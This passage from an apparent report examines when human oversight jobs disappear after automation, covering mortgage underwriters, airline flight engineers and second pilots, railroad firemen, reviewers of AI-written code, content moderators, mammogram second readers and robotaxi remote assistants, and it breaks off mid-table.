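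Underwriting decisions went from taking days or weeks to taking minutes, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that the average time from application to closing fell by only about four days. Foote and colleagues find that refinancing became about ten business days faster than before 1995. They find no such improvement for house purchases, where the buyer and seller often choose the closing date to suit their moves.

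The effect on staffing is harder to establish, because none of these studies counts underwriters. Countrywide, a large lender that introduced its own system in 1993, mainly wanted to process more loans per employee. Fannie Mae put the saving at up to $1,500 a loan, but it was promoting its own software, and the figure covers more than underwriters' pay. Lending also grew, so the number of underwriters may not have fallen even if each one handled more loans.

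The new rules had large effects outside the lender. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of Loan Prospector with early users of Fannie Mae's system, which at first mostly automated the old manual guidelines. Lenders had generally chosen the system of the company they already sold loans to, so the choice probably had little to do with their borrowers. Lenders using Loan Prospector made about 10% more loans that were large relative to income, and house prices rose faster where those lenders had a larger market share. House prices in different places also moved together more closely when their lenders used the same system. A flaw in a shared system would affect many lenders at once, unlike a mistake by a single underwriter.

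Software affected how carefully lenders checked loans, but their share of the losses seems to have mattered too. When Freddie Mac agreed to buy accepted loans without further analysis, a lender that continued to review them would mostly have been protecting Freddie Mac from losses. After house prices fell in the late 2000s, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae more often made lenders buy back loans they had underwritten incorrectly, which shifted more of the losses to lenders. Foote and colleagues think that lenders followed the rules more carefully as a result, and that this probably lengthened processing times.

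### What cost share got right and wrong

None of the sources gives a true cost share, which limits how strictly these cases can test the predictions. The other facts on the common list are easier to fill in:

| | AT&T operators | Cabot Bank clerks | Mortgage underwriters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost share | None found; 65% of industry staff in 1920 | None found; only pay and headcounts | None found for the 1990s |
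| Ease of replacement | Low until the late 1910s, then high for local calls | High for legible amounts, low for exceptions | High for ordinary borrowers, low for those without credit histories |
| Response of demand to price | No estimate found; calls grew strongly | No estimate found; volume grew through acquisitions | No estimate found; looser rules increased borrowing |
| Who bears the loss from an error | Mostly the caller, who loses time | The bank or its customer | The buyer of the loan, or the lender if it must buy the loan back; also the borrower |
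| Protection | Regulators had to approve price changes; no rule found that required operators | Rules on returning paper checks | Freddie Mac required manual review of "caution" loans |
| What happened | Removal, city by city, 1919–1978 | Removal for legible amounts from 1994; 28% fewer exceptions clerks by the end of 1996 | Removal of the human risk judgment for accepted loans from 1995 |

Cost was a fairly good predictor of where a company looked for savings. AT&T and Cabot Bank both automated tasks that took a lot of labor, and AT&T began in the large cities, where it had the most to save.

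Labor's share of costs was a poor guide to timing. Operators made up most of the telephone workforce, yet the last of them worked until 59 years after AT&T's first conversion to dial service. Underwriters were probably a small part of the cost of a mortgage, as they still seem to be, and software took over much of their judgment within about a decade. The cost of installing the replacement explains the timing better. Dial service required new equipment in every exchange and a new telephone for every customer, while a lender needed only a desktop computer and Freddie Mac's software. In this respect, most AI systems are closer to the underwriting software.

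The replacement of underwriters is also evidence that a role's low cost does not protect it. Saving their pay was only one reason to replace them. During the refinancing boom of 1992–93, loans took two months to close on average, and lenders wanted to process more of them. Freddie Mac also wanted fewer defaults and, later, more loans to buy. Nobody could have inferred these other motives from an underwriter's share of the cost.

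A cost share also describes a whole job, but machines usually take over part of one. The proof machine operator's pay covered typing amounts and tracing mistakes. The software took over much of the typing, and the bank then paid people more to trace mistakes. An analyst who knew only the cost of the old job could not have predicted that.

AT&T and Freddie Mac could also measure how well automation worked before relying on it. AT&T spent a decade comparing connection times and error rates, and Freddie Mac could wait three years and count missed payments. An employer can't easily run such a test if its reviewers look for errors that take much longer to appear or that only outsiders notice. It might keep its reviewers because it lacks evidence about the alternative, or replace them without knowing which errors they caught.

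## Flight engineers, locomotive firemen and second pilots

Accidents are too rare for an airline to decide whether it needs a third person in the cockpit by counting failures, as Freddie Mac did with its software. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, found 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets in ten years, and investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in only 74. Flight engineers spent much of each flight watching machinery in case it failed, as firemen did on diesel locomotives and second pilots still do. Because an error they missed could kill people, these jobs are the closest precedents for high-stakes human oversight of AI.

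### How airliners got a third seat

The first flight engineers were mechanics. Pan American put them on its Latin American flights in 1933 because it had few mechanics on the ground there, according to a history in FAA World (1981), the staff magazine of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers gained a job in the cockpit with the four-engine airliners of the 1940s. The DC-3, the most common prewar airliner, had 188 items that needed the pilots' attention, and the DC-6 had 445. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but an engineer with a separate panel looked after 395 of them.

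After a series of crashes in 1947, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at takeoff. The lack of an engineer had not caused any of the crashes, and the rule did not cover the 73,000-pound DC-4, the aircraft involved in most of them. American Airlines objected that an engineer would have nothing to do on its DC-6s, which had no engineer's panel. The role was meant to relieve the pilots of work, but the board replied that an engineer on those aircraft could sit in the spare seat and keep watch as an extra pair of eyes.

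*Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958) examined a dispute at Eastern Air Lines, which employed about 600 flight engineers. It concluded that the argument over the crew was mainly between the pilots' union, which wanted a qualified pilot in the third cockpit seat, and the engineers' union, which wanted a mechanic. Some airlines avoided strikes by carrying both, so their first jets flew with four people in the cockpit, one of whom had no meaningful duties.

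This looks less wasteful when compared with the cost of a strike. Time reported that mechanic-engineers earned at most $12,000 a year, while Western Air Lines was losing $35,000 a day in a strike over the third seat. One day's loss would have paid almost three engineers for a year. Like Marshall's plasterers, the engineers were a small group that could stop the whole business, and giving in to them cost little.

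### One aircraft, four dates

In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight limit and began to set the minimum crew for each new aircraft by the amount of work needed to fly it. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, had meanwhile adopted a policy that almost all new jets must carry three pilots.

Several airlines therefore flew the 737 with a third pilot whom the FAA did not require. He sat in a seat that an FAA inspector could claim without notice, so the airline couldn't give him any essential duties, as the second part of the history in FAA World (1981) explains. Its account and the task force's chronology show how long he lasted:

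| Airline | What removed the third pilot from the 737 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha | An arbitrator's ruling | 1971 |
| Frontier | A new contract with its pilots | 1976 |
| Wien | A settlement after a 21-month strike | 1979 |
| United | A new contract with its pilots | 1981 |

The airlines all had the same aircraft and federal permission to fly it with two pilots. Conditions differed somewhat (Aloha's arbitrator cited fair weather and light traffic), but most of the ten-year spread came from labor relations. Even with federal permission, an airline needed its pilots or an arbitrator to agree before it could remove the third pilot.

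### What the third person cost

A third crew member raised an airline's operating costs by 3% to 5%, according to the 1980 Christian Science Monitor article *Storm over crew sizes rattles troubled airline industry*. FAA World put the cost at up to $200,000 a year for each jet, including training. An airline needed four crews to keep one aircraft fully in use, so this was about $50,000 a person. Neither publication gives a source for its figure, and airlines had an interest in high estimates. If the percentages are right, the third crew member accounted for less than 5% of operating costs.

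Airlines and manufacturers still tried to eliminate the third crew member, even though the role was a small share of costs. Flying its 737s with three pilots cost Western $4 million a year, and Aloha and others said they would cancel orders for any new aircraft that required a third crew member. According to Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck*, the company thought its 757 and 767 needed at least the option of a two-person cockpit to remain competitive, because it would save weight and operating costs.

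### The evidence before the 1981 task force

The dispute reached a crisis in August 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a longer and heavier DC-9, to fly with two pilots. ALPA threatened to stop work nationwide for a day. In March 1981 President Reagan asked McLucas, a former head of the FAA, to lead a three-man review of that decision and of the crews planned for the 757, the 767 and other new jets. The union promised to accept the result.

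ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, though it did not claim that two were unsafe. The third could spot other aircraft, share the work in an emergency and take over if a pilot collapsed. Manufacturers and airlines answered that a person with too little to do gets bored and distracts the others. Both sides had money or jobs at stake. Individual pilots mostly trusted the crew size they were used to.

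The task force compared accident rates from 1971 to 1980:

| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from passengers and crew hurt by turbulence on the Boeing 747. In the bottom row, two-person crews did about 65% worse. The task force gave more weight to departures than to hours because most accidents happen near airports.

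The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. These counts are too small to rule out a large difference in accident rates. A standard 95% range for the two-person rate per departure runs from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40% above it.

Small choices about which accidents to count could also reverse a result. The FAA had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after excluding accidents that the crew could not have affected. McLucas and colleagues applied the same criteria more consistently, which removed another 50 accidents, and the two-person rate was then slightly higher, though not significantly. They also searched the accident files and found that no investigator had considered the effect of crew size.

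Reports of lesser incidents gave the union some support. Two-person crews reported significantly more departures from their assigned altitude than three-person crews. But reporting was voluntary, and the task force could work out the crew size in only 86 of 149 reports from two-engine aircraft. In near-collisions where three-person crews reported having time to react, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, about the share expected if all three were equally likely to see it first. That figure also doesn't show how often the pilots would have seen the other aircraft too late without the third person.

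The task force countered with a study of landing accidents, which found that the third person had warned the pilot in only two of twelve cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study left out flights on which a warning prevented an accident.

### What the workload tests measured

Douglas, which made the DC-9-80, estimated how much physical effort each task required and how much time the crew had for it. It then joined the FAA in flying the aircraft as a "mini-airline", on typical routes with bad weather, broken equipment and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. Observers recorded the flights, and the pilots rated their workload.

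ALPA objected that the timing method ignored mental effort and that averages hid the busiest moments. The union counted the duties listed in aircraft manuals and found more per person in two-person crews. The task force accepted some of the criticism but thought the union's method was worse, because many of the duties took place on the ground, when there was no hurry, and a count doesn't measure how hard each duty is or how quickly one follows another.

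All these methods tested whether two people could do the work, but none measured how many errors a third would catch. The unions proposed measuring this by testing each new aircraft in a realistic simulator with both crew sizes. The task force rejected the idea because it thought that differences in training, personality and cockpit design would hide the effect of crew size in any practical experiment.

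This gap mattered less because the regulations required a manufacturer to show only that its proposed crew was sufficient for safe operation, not that a larger crew would be no safer. The task force found that the DC-9-80 met this standard and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same conclusion about a third crew member on the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, but said only that two people could "potentially" fly them safely, because nobody had yet tested those aircraft in flight.

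### Did the third person add any safety?

Airlines could plausibly defend removing the pilot in the 737's spare seat by saying that this pilot had no essential duties and so added nothing to safety. The accident figures can't establish the same for flight engineers in general. They compare different aircraft on different routes, and the two-person aircraft had cockpits that automated much of the engineer's work or moved it within the pilots' reach. The figures are evidence that a redesigned cockpit with two people was about as safe as an older one with three, but not that an older cockpit would have been as safe without its engineer.

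A stronger defense is that the third person probably cost too much for whatever safety he added. Suppose a jet makes 2,500 flights a year, so the third person's $200,000 comes to $80 a flight. If he prevented one in ten of the crew-related accidents that two-person crews had, airlines would be paying about $550 million per accident prevented. If he prevented more than a quarter of them, which is near the maximum consistent with the accident figures, the price would still be about $200 million. Some of these accidents only damaged the aircraft, and the task force had other uses for the money, such as equipment to prevent collisions.

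This calculation could justify removing a crew member even if a few people died as a result, so it differs from the claim of "no safety lost". Whether airlines could be trusted to make the calculation depends on how much a crash would hurt them. The task force argued that an airline would not knowingly drop someone it needed, because accidents scare away passengers and can kill executives and their families, who also fly. That incentive is much weaker when an error harms a stranger and nobody traces it back to the organization.

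### How quickly the seat disappeared

The task force reported on July 2, 1981. Six weeks later, United's pilots ratified a contract that let the airline fly the 737 with two people and the 767 with whatever crew the FAA approved. Boeing had reluctantly planned a three-person cockpit for the 767, but in 1982 it delivered both the 767 and the 757 with two-person cockpits, according to Flight International. Eastern, the first customer for the 757, had earlier agreed under union pressure to keep the third seat, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Only the Australian airline Ansett ordered the 767 with a flight engineer's station, according to Australian Aviation's *The 767 Comes to Australia*.

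In 1965, ten airlines had a total of 39 two-crew jets, which carried two pilots and no flight engineer. By the end of 1983, 227 airlines had 2,457 of them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989). In the US, these jets made 42% of scheduled passenger departures in 1980. Older aircraft with an engineer's panel kept their engineers, so the job disappeared as airlines replaced their fleets.

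Throughout these years, airlines could save money by removing the third person, and evidence of safety allowed them to do so on each new aircraft. The date at a particular airline usually depended on its union. According to FAA World, the union at United changed its position partly because of the task force and partly because US airlines were deregulated. A union official said that the extra pilot put them "in a very unfavorable competitive position". Once passengers could choose a cheaper airline, the cost that the union imposed on United also threatened its members' jobs.

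### Firemen without a fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire, watched the water in the boiler and helped the engineer look out for signals. Diesels have no fire to feed, but in 1937 US railroads agreed with the firemen's union to employ firemen on them as well. The union defended the job by arguing that the fireman was a second lookout and a backup if the engineer collapsed, much as pilots later defended the third seat in the cockpit.

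Some states also required firemen by law. Arkansas passed "full-crew" laws in 1907 and 1913, and railroads later argued in court that diesels had made the laws pointless. In 1968 the US Supreme Court found the evidence on safety conflicting, so it upheld the laws and left the decision to the state's legislature. Courts could likewise defer to legislatures on laws that require human staff for AI systems.

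Railroads had tried for years to remove firemen, and in 1963 Congress ordered binding arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators allowed railroads to eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. Firemen with long service could stay until they retired or left, so some remained well after their work was no longer needed. The technology that made them unnecessary had by then been available for more than 25 years. The timing depended on permission even more clearly than it had in aviation, because no regulator had to certify that a train could run safely without a fireman.

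The dispute has since moved to the conductor, usually the only other person on a US freight train besides the engineer. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring at least two people on most trains, though it admitted that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that the evidence did not justify a rule. In April 2024, under another administration and with little new evidence on accidents, it issued a rule requiring two people on most trains, with some exceptions and a process for railroads to apply to use one-person crews.

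### Why the second pilot is still there

US rules have required a copilot on larger airliners since 1931. In 1930, an airline executive complained that having so many crew members on aircraft carrying about seven passengers was an "economic absurdity". Larger aircraft spread the pilots' pay over many more passengers, but airlines still have a reason to want fewer pilots, especially on long flights, where they carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting.

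Airbus has proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, an arrangement called extended minimum crew operations. Both pilots would still be on board for takeoff and landing, so this would reduce human oversight rather than remove it. Airbus would gain if airlines could run its aircraft with fewer pilots. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) opposes the idea, and the union also has an interest in protecting its members' jobs. The union warns that a lone pilot could fall ill, miss an error that a colleague would have caught, or have to leave the cockpit empty to use the toilet.

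ALPA also points out that pilots deal with malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, and estimates that 99.9994% of the malfunctions in which they intervene do not end in an accident. These figures are a good argument against flying without pilots, but they don't show how much a second pilot adds, because the flights all had at least two and nobody recorded which problems one pilot could have handled.

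NASA and the FAA have since run the sort of experiment that the 1981 task force thought impractical. Thirty-six airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque (Werfelman, 2018, *Cutting Back?*). They flew in pairs, in pairs with one pilot resting behind a device that blocked sight and sound, and alone. Some flights included failures such as a fuel leak or a runaway rudder trim. In a runaway trim, the mechanism that holds the rudder at a steady setting moves without the pilot's command.

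Every pilot landed safely, even when flying alone. But pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload when something failed, and they skipped tasks and made more errors than pilots who could call back a resting colleague. Full pairs followed checklists more accurately and held their flight path better. The pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong, but they disagreed widely about the resting arrangement. Some thought a trained person on the ground could make single-pilot flight more acceptable, a role similar to the remote staff who support driverless cars.

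The pilots' ratings deserve some caution because the pilots were judging whether airlines need people like them, and in 1981 pilots used to three-person crews had distrusted two-person crews. The errors and workload are better evidence, but they apply to a cockpit built for two, just as removing the engineer from an older jet would have tested a cockpit built for three. NASA's researchers concluded that single-pilot flight would need much more capable automation, including a reliable way to detect that the pilot is incapacitated.

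The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned research on single-pilot cruise and single-pilot flight. In 2025 the researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, they could not sufficiently show that single-pilot cruise was as safe as flying with two pilots. Their concerns included illness, drowsiness, grogginess after waking, and the loss of cross-checking. So far, the lack of proof of safety has held back the change. A union contract could delay it further even if a regulator were satisfied, as happened with the 737.

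The lack of conclusive evidence was a reason to drop the flight engineer, but it is now a reason to keep the second pilot. Two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures by 1981, so anyone who wanted a third person had to show that he would help. Single-pilot airliners have no such record, and the burden is now on those who want to remove the second pilot to show that it would do no harm. ALPA fears that allowing one pilot during the cruise would set a precedent for flying whole trips with one. It has some reason to worry, because the record of the small two-pilot jets of the 1960s was among the main evidence for flying the much larger 767 without an engineer.

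## Code, content moderation, mammography and driverless cars

Crashes were too rare for airlines to count the errors that a third crew member prevented. Software companies have better data. Engineers submit each change to the code as a pull request, and a colleague traditionally approves it before it goes live. The company records who approved it, how long that took and whether anyone later had to undo it.

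### Why code review became the slow step

Code review used to keep up because experienced engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Review*). AI agents now write code in seconds, but people read it no faster than before, so finished code waits for review. At Assembled, a software company, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents (Wang, 2026, *Code review bottlenecks*).

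The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized company that makes customer support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

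Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Average output had risen from 21 to 44 pull requests a month by then, but that increase also reflects other changes at the company.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
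| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Before the target, people reviewed 89 of every 100 changes and skipped 11. Later, for every 100 changes there had been before, there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and skipped about 99. More people were reviewing, and together they reviewed more than twice as many changes, but the number that no person checked rose ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so the company made human review lighter as well as dropping it for some changes. These are trends at a single company with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about AI's effect than the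 output figures.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were more likely to fix a bug in the same repository within a week, but they were also more likely to add a feature, by nearly the same amount, which suggests they were busier. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Also, the company can undo a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code.

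Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, found worse results among 22,000 developers. According to Osmani, incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams went from low to high AI use. Both results could be right, because companies can fix an incident without undoing the change that caused it.

These studies didn't measure what a review costs, but their output figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer costs $16,000 a month, or $100 an hour, and a full review takes 15 minutes. At 21 pull requests a month, each one costs about $755 in pay, and the $25 review is about 3% of that. At 44 a month, each costs about $361 in pay plus $19 for the company's main AI coding tool, and the review is nearly 7% of the total. Review's share rises as writing code gets cheaper, but it stays far below the 91% in the earlier example because people's time is still most of the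 cost of a change.

Delay was probably the stronger reason to cut human review. Before output surged, 90% of the changes that a person commented on were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because it sent a smaller share of changes to careful reviewers.

### What goes live without a human check

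Some companies now decide in advance which code changes can skip a human reviewer. Vercel, a web-hosting company, had a language model sort changes by risk (*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). Meta's RADAR system combines a risk score, fixed rules and an AI reviewer (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has a similar system (*AI is approving our pull requests*).

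| Company | What can go live without a human reviewer | What still needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Styling, documentation, tests, reorganized code, features that are switched off | Logins, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure, any change to 100 or more files |
| Meta | AI-written changes from approved sources, typically if they score among the safest 20% or 50%; by default, only the safest 5% of changes that people write | Open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules, anything in which the AI reviewer finds a risk |
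| Intercom | Small changes that pass the AI reviewer | Large changes, unless the engineer breaks them up; any change for which an engineer wants a human review |

At Vercel, 58% of changes to the repository now go live without a human reviewer. Before the experiment, people approved more than half of all changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. The risk assessment costs about 5.4 cents per change, which would pay for two seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. It is meant to judge how dangerous a change could be, not to find its mistakes, so Vercel seems to have dropped some of the review of low-risk changes instead of automating it.

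During the experiment, Vercel had to undo none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 that people still reviewed. With samples this small, the true share of unreviewed changes that need undoing could be as high as 0.6%, compared with the 0.4% observed for reviewed ones. The experiment is good evidence against a large rise in faults but can't rule out a modest one. The model also failed to label about 8% of security changes as high-risk, though a separate rule requires human approval for certain protected files.

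Human review of the riskier changes seems to have improved. Reviewers handled about five pull requests a week, down from 13, and raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk changes, up from 6%. But the only change that caused an incident and a rollback during the experiment was one the model had flagged as high-risk and a person had approved.

Meta's system, RADAR, is much larger, having reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 of them live. Engineers undid RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. These lower rates are weak evidence that RADAR reviews better than people do, because Meta designed it to choose the safest changes. A fair comparison would assign similar changes at random to RADAR and to human reviewers. After RADAR approves an AI-written change, a person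 can still reject it during a delay before it goes live, so the human role changes from approver to monitor.

Over 19% of Intercom's pull requests go live with no human reviewer. Intercom reports that it undid 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39% of those written by people. But these rates compare who wrote the code rather than who reviewed it, and people may give AI the easier work. Intercom also asked its auditors to confirm that automated approval met their standards, and Vercel argues that such standards require a consistent, documented process, not a human reviewer.

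In open-source AI projects, the decline in human review depends on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organizations and found that, throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%.

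There is also some evidence on whether AI reviewers share blind spots, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warned. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93% of these were flagged by only one tool. The tools evidently look for different things, so using several should catch more errors. But some of the flags may have been false alarms, and the test could not reveal errors that all four missed.

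### Moderators at TikTok and Meta

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. TikTok had a trust and safety team of 40,000 people in early 2025, according to the OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025). The company expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024, according to TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). We can't calculate a cost share from that budget without TikTok's total costs, and it probably covers technology as well as staff. But it does show how much a company can spend when it makes the same kind of decision many millions of times.

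TikTok dismissed all 300 of its moderators in the Netherlands in September 2024 and then announced that it would replace about 500 people in Malaysia, according to Briefly's *Hundreds of TikTok UK moderator jobs at risk*. The Morning Star reported that TikTok later put several hundred jobs at risk in Britain, where it had more than 2,500 staff. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut another 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

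Together these cuts come to perhaps 4% of the 40,000. That figure could overstate how many people AI has replaced, because TikTok planned to move the British work to other offices and outside contractors. It could also be too low, because smaller cuts may not have made the news.

The automated share of the work is much higher. Software removed 80% of the rule-breaking content that TikTok took down in 2024, and later more than 85%. But these percentages leave out harmful posts that nobody caught, and they don't show how many removals were mistakes.

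Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It said it would use the new systems once they consistently performed better than its current methods. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. These are Meta's own results for one kind of content, and without the original error rate it's hard to know how many mistakes remain.

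Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages, so Meta may check more posts with fewer human reviewers. People will keep the more consequential decisions, such as reports to law enforcement and account appeals, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. Vendors' staff are already losing work. A Dublin contractor that does moderation and AI training put 720 jobs at risk in 2026, RMIT reports.

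RMIT also reports that 140 former moderators at one firm had diagnoses of severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Replacing moderators with software spares people some of this harm, most of which would not appear in the platform's own costs.

Users bear most of the loss from moderation errors, because they see harmful posts or the platform wrongly removes their own. British law now shifts some of that loss to platforms, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global turnover. The risk of a fine did not stop TikTok from proposing cuts to its British staff at about the time these rules took effect. It may have judged that software and staff elsewhere would satisfy the regulator.

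### The second reader of a mammogram

In many European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator decides difficult cases. Even so, screening in Germany detected only about 70% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. It randomly assigned women in the national screening program to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists could also use the software's findings.

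*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the interim safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later results:

| | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interim: cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Interim: women called back | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Interim: false positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Later: cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
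| Later: radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |
| Later: cancers found between screenings | 12% lower | – |

The interim difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance. The last row matters most for judging what radiologists missed, because it counts cancers found after a clear result and before the next screening. The reduction in these cancers was not statistically significant either, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was no worse. Screening with AI support also caught 6.7 percentage points more of all cancers, and in both groups screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

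If only one radiologist had read each examination, the workload would have fallen by 50%. It fell by 44%, so only about 12% of women in the AI group had a second reader. For every 1,000 women, radiologists did about 880 fewer readings and found 1.4 more cancers.

MASAI, however, both removed most second readings and gave the remaining reader AI support. Its results are strong evidence that one radiologist with AI does at least as well as two without it, but they don't show that a second radiologist would find nothing more once AI was in use. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists plus an independent AI reader did better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A health service could therefore use AI to find more cancers with the same staff, or to maintain its standard with fewer staff.

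Some cancers are also in the examinations that only one radiologist reads. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of the software on past mammograms. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 94%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist sees. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers found between screenings, so one radiologist would have read the rest alone.

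None of these sources reports a national program that has dropped the second reader. European guidelines recommend double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, and Germany's program requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Both papers mention a shortage of radiologists, and guidelines now extend screening to more age groups, so if programs do drop the second reader, the radiologists will probably have plenty of other work.

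The sources don't give a price for the second reading either. If a radiologist costs $150 an hour and takes a minute per examination, the second reading costs $2.50 per woman. At MASAI's workload, AI would save the program money if it cost less than about $2.20 per woman. The loss from a missed cancer is far larger than either sum, and the woman bears most of it.

### Safety drivers and remote assistants

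A robotaxi can have two kinds of human overseer. A safety driver sits in the car, monitors the road and can take over at any moment. A remote assistant works in an office and handles exceptions when a car sends a request for help.

Waymo, the leading US operator, carries passengers without a safety driver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They don't watch the cars continuously, so for most of a trip nobody at Waymo is checking the car's decisions. Some other companies still put staff in their vehicles. Motional typically did so in early 2026, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office based on answers from seven companies.

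Waymo's figures allow a rough comparison of what assistants and safety drivers cost. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. With 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes per ride, or about $1.20 if an hour costs $40. The true cost is probably lower, because about half of the assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles per ride, including empty trips. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a safety driver would spend half an hour on each ride and cost $20 at the same hourly rate.

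A company with a safety driver in every car pays about as much for labor as an ordinary taxi firm, and it also pays for the technology. This case fits the prediction that expensive roles go first well, but it isn't much of a test, because companies develop driverless cars largely to do without the driver.

Remote assistants have limited authority. They give advice when a car requests help with a confusing situation, and Waymo's software can accept or reject it. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of the US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said this had never happened outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph.

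All seven companies told the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software's ability to reject advice is a check on the human, but it has failed at least once. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether one assistant for 43 cars reflects very capable software or overstretched staff.

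No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Companies decide for themselves how much connection delay is acceptable and whether staff need a US driver's license, which Waymo doesn't require of its overseas assistants. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked the US road-safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on legislation. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a separate federal proposal from July 2026 that aims to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

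### Cost share against removal

| | Code reviewers | Moderators | Second mammogram readers | Safety drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
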